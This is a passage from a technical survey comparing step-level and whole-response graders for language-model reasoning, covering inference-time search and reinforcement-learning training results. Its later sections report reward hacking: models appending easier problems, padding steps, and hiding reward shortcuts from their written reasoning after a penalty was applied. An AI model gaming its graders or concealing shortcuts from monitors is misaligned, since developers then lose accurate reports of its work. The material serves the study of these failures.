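A grader has to score prefixes to save some of that writing. In beam search, the model writes several candidates for the next step, the grader scores each resulting prefix, and the search keeps only the best few. If the search keeps four prefixes and tries six next steps for each, the grader compares 24 prefixes at every step. Keeping only one prefix gives greedy search. Monte Carlo tree search extends prefixes to complete responses and uses the scores of those responses to decide where to explore next. The simplest method, pruning, scores all the prefixes once and drops the worst.

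Pruning can more than halve the number of steps a model writes. Writing 64 responses of 10 steps each takes 640 steps. If the model writes three steps of each and finishes only the best 16, it writes 64 × 3 + 16 × 7 = 304 steps.

The grader's own computation reduces the saving. If it writes an analysis of each prefix that takes as much computation as two steps of the solution, the 64 analyses add the equivalent of 128 steps, for a total of 432. If it analyses each of the three steps separately, the total is 688, which is more than it would take to finish all 64 responses and take a vote. A grader that only outputs a number uses far less computation. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.0005 seconds per response for graders of this kind, and 0.057 seconds for one that wrote ten analyses first.

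Pruning can also remove the responses that would have succeeded. If only two of the 64 would reach the right answer, keeping 16 at random loses both 56% of the time. A grader with an 80% chance of keeping each one loses both only 4% of the time if its mistakes are independent, but they may not be. For example, Response E writes the wrong line 5x = 6x + 14 and corrects it in the next step. A grader that checks correctness and prunes after step 2 will drop every response of this kind.

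For this purpose, value is a better score than correctness. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) identifies value as the best possible score for a search that commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. A good estimate of value would give E's first two lines credit for the chance that the model corrects its mistake. The paper adds that learned graders generally can't guarantee safe pruning, which requires a test that never rejects a prefix that could still succeed. Such a test exists for the Game of 24, where a program can try every way of combining the remaining numbers. It is hard to imagine one for ordinary written reasoning, since a model can always write that it has gone wrong and start again.

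### Lightman and colleagues' comparison

The best-known evidence that step-level grading helps at inference comes from a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues. They tested whether a step-level or a whole-answer grader was better at choosing among finished responses, all written by one model based on GPT-4. They did not use the graders to prune or search.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 human step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on final-answer checks of 100 solutions per problem, a training set about ten times as large. The test used 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 sampled responses to each. The PRM's top-ranked response had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems.

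The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting for every number of responses, and its lead grew as that number rose. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more responses, presumably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong response that it scored above the correct ones. Weighted voting with the PRM's scores was not noticeably better than best-of-N.

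This comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two graders learned from different solutions, and most of the PRM's had wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues' smaller-scale experiment, with the large PRM in place of human labellers, removes this difference. Three kinds of grader learned from identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and then chose among 500 responses:

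- the first learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first error
- the second learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution
- the third learned from final-answer checks

The graders trained on step labels did best at every training set size, and the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions worked better as training labels than answer checks did. The solutions were the same, so the differences must come from the labels. Lightman and colleagues argue that outcome labels provide little information about hard problems. Most attempts contain an error somewhere, so a grader learns little from one more failed attempt unless a step label shows where it failed.

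The experiment compared equal numbers of solutions, even though step labels from people cost far more than answer checks, which are nearly free. The results suggest that a large amount of outcome supervision can match a small amount of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues use this to explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had far fewer step labels, found little difference between the two kinds of supervision.

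They also tested the large graders on recent AP exams, which American secondary school students take after university-level courses, and on a recent AMC, a mathematics competition. The models could not have seen these exams in training, and the graders were given 100 responses per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
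| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234.) The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC.

In all these experiments, a chosen response counted as a success if its final answer was right. Response B would have counted, so the figures don't show how often the PRM chose sound reasoning. The PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The model counted five ways of exchanging balls of the same colour but missed that Bob would have two balls of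 that colour to choose from. The PRM accepted the step, and the final answer was 1/6 instead of 1/3.

The 78.2% is now out of date. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports 95.2% on the same 500 problems, now a benchmark called MATH-500, from a majority vote over 12 responses by the open model Qwen3-235B. At least one of the 12 responses was right for 98.6% of the problems, so even a perfect grader choosing among them would gain only 3.4 percentage points over the vote.

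### Graders that write out their judgement

Lightman and colleagues' graders output only numbers. A developer can instead have a reasoning model analyse each response in writing before giving a verdict, but this leaves less computation for sampling responses. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tested this tradeoff. Three models answered questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. Trained graders chose among up to 64 responses to each question, while reasoning models with no training as graders chose among 8, to keep the total computation comparable.

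| Grader | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| ORM that outputs a score (27 billion parameters) | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| PRM that outputs a score (72 billion) | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Reasoning model judging the whole response (32 billion) | 51.1% | not tested |
| The same model judging each step | 50.3% | not tested |
| Average of its two scores | 52.0% | not tested |

A single response was right 38.2% of the time. The reasoning model did about as well with 8 responses as the much larger PRM did with 64. Judging each step took about ten analyses per response, yet a single analysis of the whole response was at least as good for choosing an answer. Averaging the two kinds of judgement helped, perhaps because they make different mistakes. The step-by-step judge seldom approved a response with a wrong final answer, but it rejected more of the right ones. The differences between the last three rows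 are small, though, and the paper's 96% interval for a best-of-8 average is about four points either way.

In the same experiment, selecting answers with a poor grader lowered accuracy. With one older PRM, accuracy fell from 40.2% with two responses to 35.5% with 64, which was worse than taking the first response.

Lee and colleagues compared ORMs and PRMs across many subjects. They trained two versions of each from the same base models, one that only outputs a score and one that writes an analysis first. In mathematics, where they had human step labels, the score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, as in 2023. Both graders that wrote an analysis did better still, and the ORM did slightly better than the PRM.

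The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and health. The two score-only graders were about equal, and the PRM that wrote an analysis fell behind. The ORM that wrote an analysis did best overall and improved results in every field.

One explanation is the length of the responses. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and a response passes only if every step does. A sound response of 5 steps then passes 90% of the time, and one of 50 steps only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that a PRM's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. For the ORM, they assume that the variance of its error is limited, which may not hold for very long responses. But in their data, too, the PRMs' accuracy fell considerably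 more than the ORMs' as responses got longer.

Their second explanation is that PRMs reject responses that recover from an error. To show this, they tested the graders on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer, and counted a grader as correct if it accepted them. The ORMs did much better. Zhang and colleagues scored graders on the same 521 solutions in the opposite way, counting a grader as correct if it located the error. Some of these solutions may recover from the error, like Response E, but others may reach the right answer by luck, like Response B, and accepting those suits only a user who wants just the answer.

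When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other responses, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so the ORMs must have been using the reasoning and not just the final answers.

The training labels also put the PRMs at a disadvantage. Outside mathematics, a language model supplied the step labels, and it made mistakes. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the human labels in mathematics, the score-only PRM got much worse. The PRM that writes an analysis was trained only on analyses that agreed with the step labels up to the first error. This filter removed many long responses and left 94,000 examples, compared with 172,000 for the corresponding ORM. The results therefore partly reflect the labels that were available, and better step labels might narrow the gap.

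Lee and colleagues recommend a score-only PRM when responses are short, step labels are reliable and speed matters. For long responses or a mixture of subjects, they recommend an ORM that writes an analysis, if the budget allows. Liu and colleagues' survey likewise finds that PRMs are often better for choosing answers to multi-step problems if reliable step scores are available.

### Votes from several models

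Voting can also compete with trained graders if the votes come from different models. Responses from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, which different models are less likely to share. In Liu's main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 responses to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, then each solved the problem once without seeing those responses. Their most common answer determined which response was selected.

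On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an ordinary majority vote over the 12 responses got 36.7% right, and having a single model score the responses got 30.0%. The panel reached 56.7%, the highest possible score, because none of the 12 responses to the other problems was right. The test is small, so the panel's lead over the majority vote is only six problems. Liu also compared the panel with four trained graders, including two PRMs. It matched the best of them on MATH-500 and beat them all on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

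The GPQA result warrants some caution because the majority vote scored only 33.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another 2026 experiment, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B averaged 65.6% on the same questions, so something in Liu's setup may have lowered the scores. A panel also can't detect a mistake that all its members share. On MMLU-Pro, all the models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions.

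### Searching with a PRM

A grader's scores are most reliable when it is choosing among finished responses. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested whether a PRM could also guide a model as it writes a response. They tested this on 23 sets of problems, using a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and a PRM of the same size released by Zhang and colleagues.

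| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, using the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.8% to 71.9% |
| Greedy search | 71.2% to 71.6% |
| Majority vote over 8 responses | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| At least one of 8 responses right | 79.8% |

None of the searches beat best-of-8, although they generated considerably more text. Greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8, while beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not. The last row shows that the model often generated a correct answer that the PRM failed to pick.

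The PRM's early scores predicted the outcome poorly. The correlation between its scores and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a response, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Cinquin and colleagues describe this as reliability declining with "reasoning depth", but the weaker scores are the earlier ones. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of value predicts the outcome less accurately when most of the response is unwritten. The PRM was also the wrong kind of grader for this search, because its developers had filtered its training labels to make it better at judging correctness, while the search used its scores as estimates of value.

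### Pruning the responses of reasoning models

Experiments from 2026 use models that write much longer responses, and the more successful experiments mostly don't use a PRM. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had reasoning models start 64 responses to each problem, stopped them after 2,048 tokens and finished only the 8 with the highest scores. The paper compared several ways of scoring these prefixes. One used a separately trained judge that reads the text, a category that includes PRMs. Another was the paper's own method, STOP, which adds a small trained component that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prefix and outputs a probability. This component was trained on the share of 32 rollouts from each prefix that reached the right answer, so its score estimates the prefix's value.

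The table shows the average accuracy of the finished responses for GPT-OSS-20B on four mathematics competitions.

| Competition | No pruning | Separate judge | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.3% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 68.0% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 45.4% | 52.9% |
| Tokens saved | | 48% to 63% | 68% to 76% |

Pruning at random would leave the average accuracy unchanged, so the separate judge did worse than chance on three of the four competitions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the judge raised accuracy by up to two points on three competitions and lowered it slightly on the fourth. STOP improved accuracy every time and saved more tokens. One point is only two or three responses on a competition with 30 problems, but STOP's gains were consistent.

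Higher average accuracy among the surviving responses doesn't guarantee a better final answer, because the majority vote may already have been right, so Bi and colleagues also compared votes with equal compute. On AIME 2025, STOP raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 84% to nearly 90%.

*Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains when early scores can affect a vote. It scores prefixes by the model's confidence, though a single such score is unreliable. If right responses far outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse, the scores hardly change the result. When the numbers are close, even weak scores can tip the vote toward the right answer.

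Pruning leaves computing capacity idle, and Gambit, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses that capacity to extend the best prefixes. It keeps a fixed number of responses in progress. At regular intervals, it drops the ones with the lowest average step scores and starts new continuations from the ones with the highest. A small network computes the scores from the model's internal state at the end of each step. Because early scores are noisy, Gambit branches only from prefixes that have reached a minimum length. It chooses the final answer by a weighted vote over the finished responses.

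The effect on a single hard problem can be large. For one AIME problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 responses midway and sampled 64 continuations of the one with the highest score. 87.5% of the continuations reached the right answer, compared with 6.2% of independent responses. This is a favourable example, and they warn that relying on a single prefix can produce confident wrong answers. Across whole competitions, Gambit scored up to 6.7 points higher on HMMT 2024 and 3.3 points higher on AIME 2025 (one problem out of 30) than methods that only prune. It also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than ordinary sampling.

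Some methods guide the search with one kind of score and choose the result with another. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that uses the language model's own probabilities to guide generation and an external reward model to score only complete responses. This avoids scoring prefixes with the reward model, which Cinquin and colleagues found least reliable there.

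These results show that scoring prefixes can still help reasoning models, but they are weak evidence for using a separate PRM to do it. They also come from fairly small open models, and both STOP and Gambit need access to the model's internal state. Customers of closed models lack that access and usually can't see the reasoning either, so they can only vote or choose among finished replies.

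## Using each level to train a model

A developer who can read a model's reasoning can also grade it and train the model on those grades. A bad reward during training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded, whereas a bad choice at inference affects only one answer.

### Learning from final answers alone

A common way to train a reasoning model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each response with its group:

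Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This quantity is also called an advantage, but unlike the advantage of a step, it belongs to a complete response.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to the fraction problem and three are right. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The algorithm makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far each update can go. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually gets its baseline from a second network. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* explains that this network is about as large as the model itself, and that GRPO avoids it by using the group's average.

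Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If Response B is one of the three right ones, GRPO reinforces its wrong line, 5x = 6x + 14, as strongly as its correct first line. It also discourages the two correct lines in Response C as strongly as the mistake at the end, if Response C is among the wrong ones. Working out which parts of a response deserve credit or blame for the result is called the credit assignment problem. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't solve this problem within a single response.

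Comparing many responses solves part of this problem. Suppose two of the three right responses are like A and one is like B, while one of the five wrong responses is like C and four are like D. D makes the same sign error as B and ends at −14. If all eight responses are equally long, the advantages for the opening lines add up as follows.

| Line | In right responses | In wrong responses | Sum of advantages |
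|---|---|---|---|
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 2 | 1 | +1.81 |
| 5x = 6x + 14 | 1 | 4 | −1.81 |

Overall, GRPO discourages the wrong line despite reinforcing it in B, because the line usually leads to a wrong answer. If the model usually made a second error that cancelled the first, the wrong line would appear mostly in responses with the right answer, and GRPO would encourage it. The final-answer check rewards lines that tend to be followed by the right answer, whether or not the lines are correct.

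In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude examine 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the responses with right answers. In one problem, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find it with the fewest weighings on a balance. The model begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest and draws conclusions that don't follow, but it still gives the right number of weighings, 2.

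Ye and colleagues calculate that if a model reasons validly with probability α, and invalid reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε, the expected reward is about α + ε(1 − α). With α = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.52, and almost a quarter of it comes from invalid reasoning.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, since every advantage is then 0. This does little harm when all the answers are right. But if a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 66% of groups, so the model learns least from the hardest problems. *VeriGate* reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the training problems in MATH, and still got none on 39.9% after one pass through them. On a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

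A developer can try to assign credit more precisely without grading any steps. In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) measure how sensitive the model's final answer is to each earlier token and give the more influential tokens more weight in the update. The measurement takes a separate forward and backward pass through the network. Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO. This method can focus training on the lines that influenced the answer, but it doesn't check whether those lines were correct. If B's sign error strongly influenced its answer, the method would reinforce that error more than GRPO does.

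### Uesato and colleagues' comparison

In the classic experiment on this question, which predates GRPO, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics by expert iteration. The model writes many solutions, a grader selects some, the model learns to imitate those, and the cycle repeats. To train on final answers, they kept solutions whose answer matched the key. In other runs, they kept the solution that an ORM scored highest, or had a PRM choose each step.

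The researchers also varied the starting point. Some models began with just five worked examples in the prompt, while others had first learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with the problems, which they count as process feedback.

They reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems for which the model got the final answer wrong. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with a right final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The annotators checked 200 such solutions from each model.

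| Starting point | Selection in training | Choice among 96 responses at the end | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | final-answer check | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | none | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | final-answer check | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | none | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
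| Human solutions | final-answer check | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows compare the purest forms of outcome and process feedback. The two models had nearly the same final-answer error, although the human solutions provided hundreds of tokens of guidance per question and the final answers only one to four. The model trained on final answers had much higher reasoning error. In one example, which the researchers picked as especially bad, the question asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model multiplies correctly and answers 12, but in its reasoning it writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

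The paper's summary gives 12.4% as the lowest reasoning error for models trained directly on final answers, but that figure covers only models that started from five examples. In the paper's table, a model trained the same way after imitating human solutions had a reasoning error of 3.7%. The summary gives 3.8% for the best process-based method and 5.5% for training with a learned ORM as the reward. Changing the starting point therefore reduced reasoning error at least as much as changing the reward did. Once a model had learned from human solutions and an ORM or PRM chose its answers, the reward used in training made little difference.

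The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators agreed, and rise to 22.8% if one annotator's objection were enough. The 5.5% figure would range from 2.6% to 8.4%. Because these ranges overlap, the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

An ORM reduced reasoning error even though its labels record only whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where a bad step is more likely to help the result.

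They advised using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Process feedback requires people who understand the task. A developer can reward a computer chip layout for using less power without knowing how to design one, but grading the individual design decisions takes an expert.

### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

DeepSeek's developers tried PRMs while building R1 and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts in the model's January 2025 paper. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. Models did not label steps well enough, and people could not label enough of them for training at that scale.

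Their other reason was reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. They considered it inevitable with a learned PRM. Retraining the PRM to keep up would take more computing power and complicate training. They still thought PRMs were useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

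Better graders have since reduced some of these difficulties. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released judge steps far better than older ones trained only on Monte Carlo labels. But the model being trained can still exploit a better grader, so later methods differ mainly in how much they let a step score change the reward.

### Keeping the final-answer check in charge

Ye and colleagues use step scores only to decide which responses the model learns from. The model writes more responses than training needs, and a program checks the final answers. A PRM then scores every step, and the method averages the scores for each response. Among responses with right answers, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages. The method aims to keep equal numbers of right and wrong responses. GRPO then trains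 the model on the kept responses, with the final-answer check as the only reward.

Suppose the filter keeps four of the eight responses to the fraction problem. If the PRM detects B's sign error, the filter keeps the two responses like A and removes B. It also tends to remove C, because most of C's steps are sound. The two right responses that remain get an advantage of +1, and the two wrong ones get −1. Training no longer reinforces B, but it doesn't penalise B either.

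Ye and colleagues compared this filter with plain GRPO and with a blended reward, which adds the average step score to the final-answer reward. The table shows mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | Filter on right answers only | Filter on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
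| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blended reward did worse than GRPO every time, although it used the same kind of step scores as the filter. Filtering only the right answers always helped, but filtering both right and wrong answers lowered Llama's accuracy, perhaps because the PRM came from the Qwen family and scored Llama's writing less reliably.

The effect on reasoning was modest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined right-answer responses to the test problems, it found flaws in 8% after GRPO and 6% after filtered training. The filter itself is also imprecise. In a test on the original Qwen model's responses, discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. Much of the drop from 26% flawed to single figures happened under GRPO too, so training on final answers can improve reasoning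 even though nothing in the reward requires it. (The 26% and the 8% come from different samples of responses.)

*VeriGate* is identical to GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from the group, so *VeriGate* uses a PRM to score each step. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the response, then normalizes these sums across the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

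Suppose a group contains only C and D, and the PRM gives 1 to a step if everything so far is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 1 | 2 | +1.79 |
| C2: 5x = 6x − 14 | 1 | 1 | +0.45 |
| C3: x = 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |
| D1: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 1 | 1 | +0.45 |
| D2: 5x = 6x + 14 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |
| D3: x = −14 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |

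GRPO would give all six steps an advantage of 0. *VeriGate* encourages the sound algebra and discourages both errors.

The paper reports average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. These are averages of relative gains, which can be large when the starting score is low. For example, the larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose by half, from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem out of 30. Mean accuracy on the six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

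The smaller model's results show how much the gate matters. The averages below are computed from the paper's scores on the six benchmarks.

| Training method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| *VeriGate* without the gate (PRM scores only) | 21.7% |
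| Product of PRM scores for every response | 10.0% |

Using the PRM only for groups with no right answers turns the worst method in the table into one of the best, while the more elaborate way of crediting steps adds only about a point. *VeriGate* is only 1.2 points ahead of Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores.

### Replacing the final-answer check with a grader

A developer can also base the model's reward on the verdict of a grader that reads the reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, did this to discourage responses that jump to the right result without deriving it. In their example, a model must find two functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it suddenly writes down the correct pair, tests it for n = 1 and declares it valid for all n.

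Mang and colleagues suspected that models can often produce the right answer before deriving it. They had their model answer competition problems without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems on which the model had made an unexplained jump, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive. The researchers consider memorised answers a likely cause but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

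To build the grader, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as checking that a division is allowed or justifying the link between two lines. They then trained a small model to score the complete response from 0 to 10, given the problem and the rubric. They call this reward process-oriented, but it is response-level evaluation because the grader gives one score to the whole response rather than a score to each step.

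They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by PPO, one with this rubric reward and the other with the final-answer check. Then they sampled up to 1,024 responses to each problem and counted how many problems had at least one response with a right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by Gemini. On AIME 2024, the share rose from 26.7% with the final-answer check to 62.6% with the rubric reward. The share with at least one right answer, regardless of reasoning, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the gain wasn't limited to how the solutions were written.

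In the responses that Mang and colleagues analysed, unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50, and failures to check a condition fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this increase to longer derivations, which give the model more chances to make mistakes.

The results of this experiment call for some caution because Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the responses from which the grader learned, and judged the outcome. Human checks found that its judgements were fairly accurate (an F1 of about 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But the researchers did not train a grader on scores that Gemini gave without rubrics, so the gain may have come from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics rather than from the rubrics. The grader also made mistakes, as 17.6% of the right-answer responses that it gave full marks were false positives.

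Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, removed the answer key as well. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On a small sample, the votes matched the researchers' own step labels 89% of the time, versus 76% for a single check. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the votes to explain its judgement of each step and then judge whether the answer is correct.

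The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using this process reward model (PRM) as the reward, and compared the result with GRPO training that checked final answers against an answer key. Mean accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 43.9% with the answer key and to 47.4% with the PRM. Training with a version of the PRM that judged steps without explaining them gave 44.1%.

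The 47.4% comes from using the PRM's final yes or no on the complete response as the reward. The PRM's step verdicts affect that reward only because it writes them before the final verdict, so this result does not show that rewarding individual steps works better than rewarding answers. It also does not show that a grader is generally better than a correct answer key, because the PRM's labels came from a much larger model than the one being trained, and some of the larger model's ability may have reached the smaller one through the reward.

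Rahman and colleagues did get a further gain from the step verdicts, by using them to adjust the credit for individual steps. If the PRM rejects a response, their method cancels the penalty on steps the PRM marked correct. If the PRM accepts a response, the method cancels the reward for steps the PRM marked wrong. Response C would then lose credit only for x = 4. On three benchmarks, accuracy rose from 41.1% with the final verdict alone to 44.0%. Of these methods, this one addresses the credit assignment problem most directly, but it needed a penalty on the number of steps to keep the model from exploiting it.

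### How models exploit step rewards

Rahman and colleagues describe a model trained without such safeguards. With no rules on the format of a response, it learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could already solve. The grader judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The rewards were for complete responses, so grading the whole response does not prevent this kind of exploit when the grader is a learned model.

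Other exploits depend on how the response is divided into steps. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the final verdict. Response C has two correct steps out of three, a share of 67%. If the model adds seven trivially true lines, the share rises to 90%, although the answer is still wrong. In one case, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training as the model broke simple additions into several lines. A different formula divided the reward by the number of steps, which led the model to put whole solutions into a single step.

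The blended reward in Ye and colleagues' experiment failed in a similar way. The responses became much longer and more repetitive because adding easy steps raised the average score. They also lost nearly all their variety, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to compare.

*VeriGate* argues mathematically that its method is harder to exploit. If a model finds a style that raises all the summed scores in a group by the same amount, or multiplies them by the same factor, the advantages don't change. This is true, but it doesn't cover padding. If every step scores 0.9, the first step's sum is 9 in a ten-step answer and 2.7 in a three-step answer, so a model can still be rewarded for splitting the same reasoning into more steps. The gate is probably the better protection, because it prevents the PRM from overruling a right answer.

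Outcome rewards have a related weakness. Rahman and colleagues used the most common answer in each group in place of the answer key. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Uesato and colleagues argue for step rewards beyond mathematics. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing from changing users' preferences. This argument assumes that the evaluators can recognise a manipulative action and that the assistant can't make a bad action look good.

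### Penalising what a model writes

A reward on written reasoning can also change what the model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that only recognises the test cases. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

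Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The remaining shortcuts would also have been harder for them to detect, since a model that writes down its plan is easier to catch. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A supporter of PRMs could reply that rewarding valid mathematics is different from penalising a model for disclosing a shortcut. Google's run penalised text about the shortcut, so the model could delete the text and still take the shortcut. In B, the line 5x = 6x + 14 is itself the error. The model can't leave that line out and still use it, and replacing it with 5x = 6x − 14 corrects the mathematics.

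That reply works if the model needs its written lines to reach the answer. If it can get the answer another way, it can leave out the faulty line or write a plausible derivation for an answer it already has. Mang and colleagues' test of direct answers suggests this is possible for many competition problems. A PRM may not detect the omission, as Sun and colleagues found when they removed essential steps from sound solutions.

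*VeriGate* provides a more direct test, because it scored the trained models' responses with a second PRM that had played no part in training.

| Training method | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from the outside PRM | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The model trained to maximise the product of step scores learned to write steps that its own grader scored as valid but an outside PRM, Math-Shepherd, did not. As in Google's run, the grader's scores improved more than the work behind the text, although this model wasn't hiding an error it had previously disclosed. *VeriGate*'s responses scored higher with Math-Shepherd, but almost none of them reached the right answer either. Math-Shepherd is a weak judge of steps, so the low score it gave the first model is better evidence that the model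 had adapted to its own grader than that its reasoning was worse.

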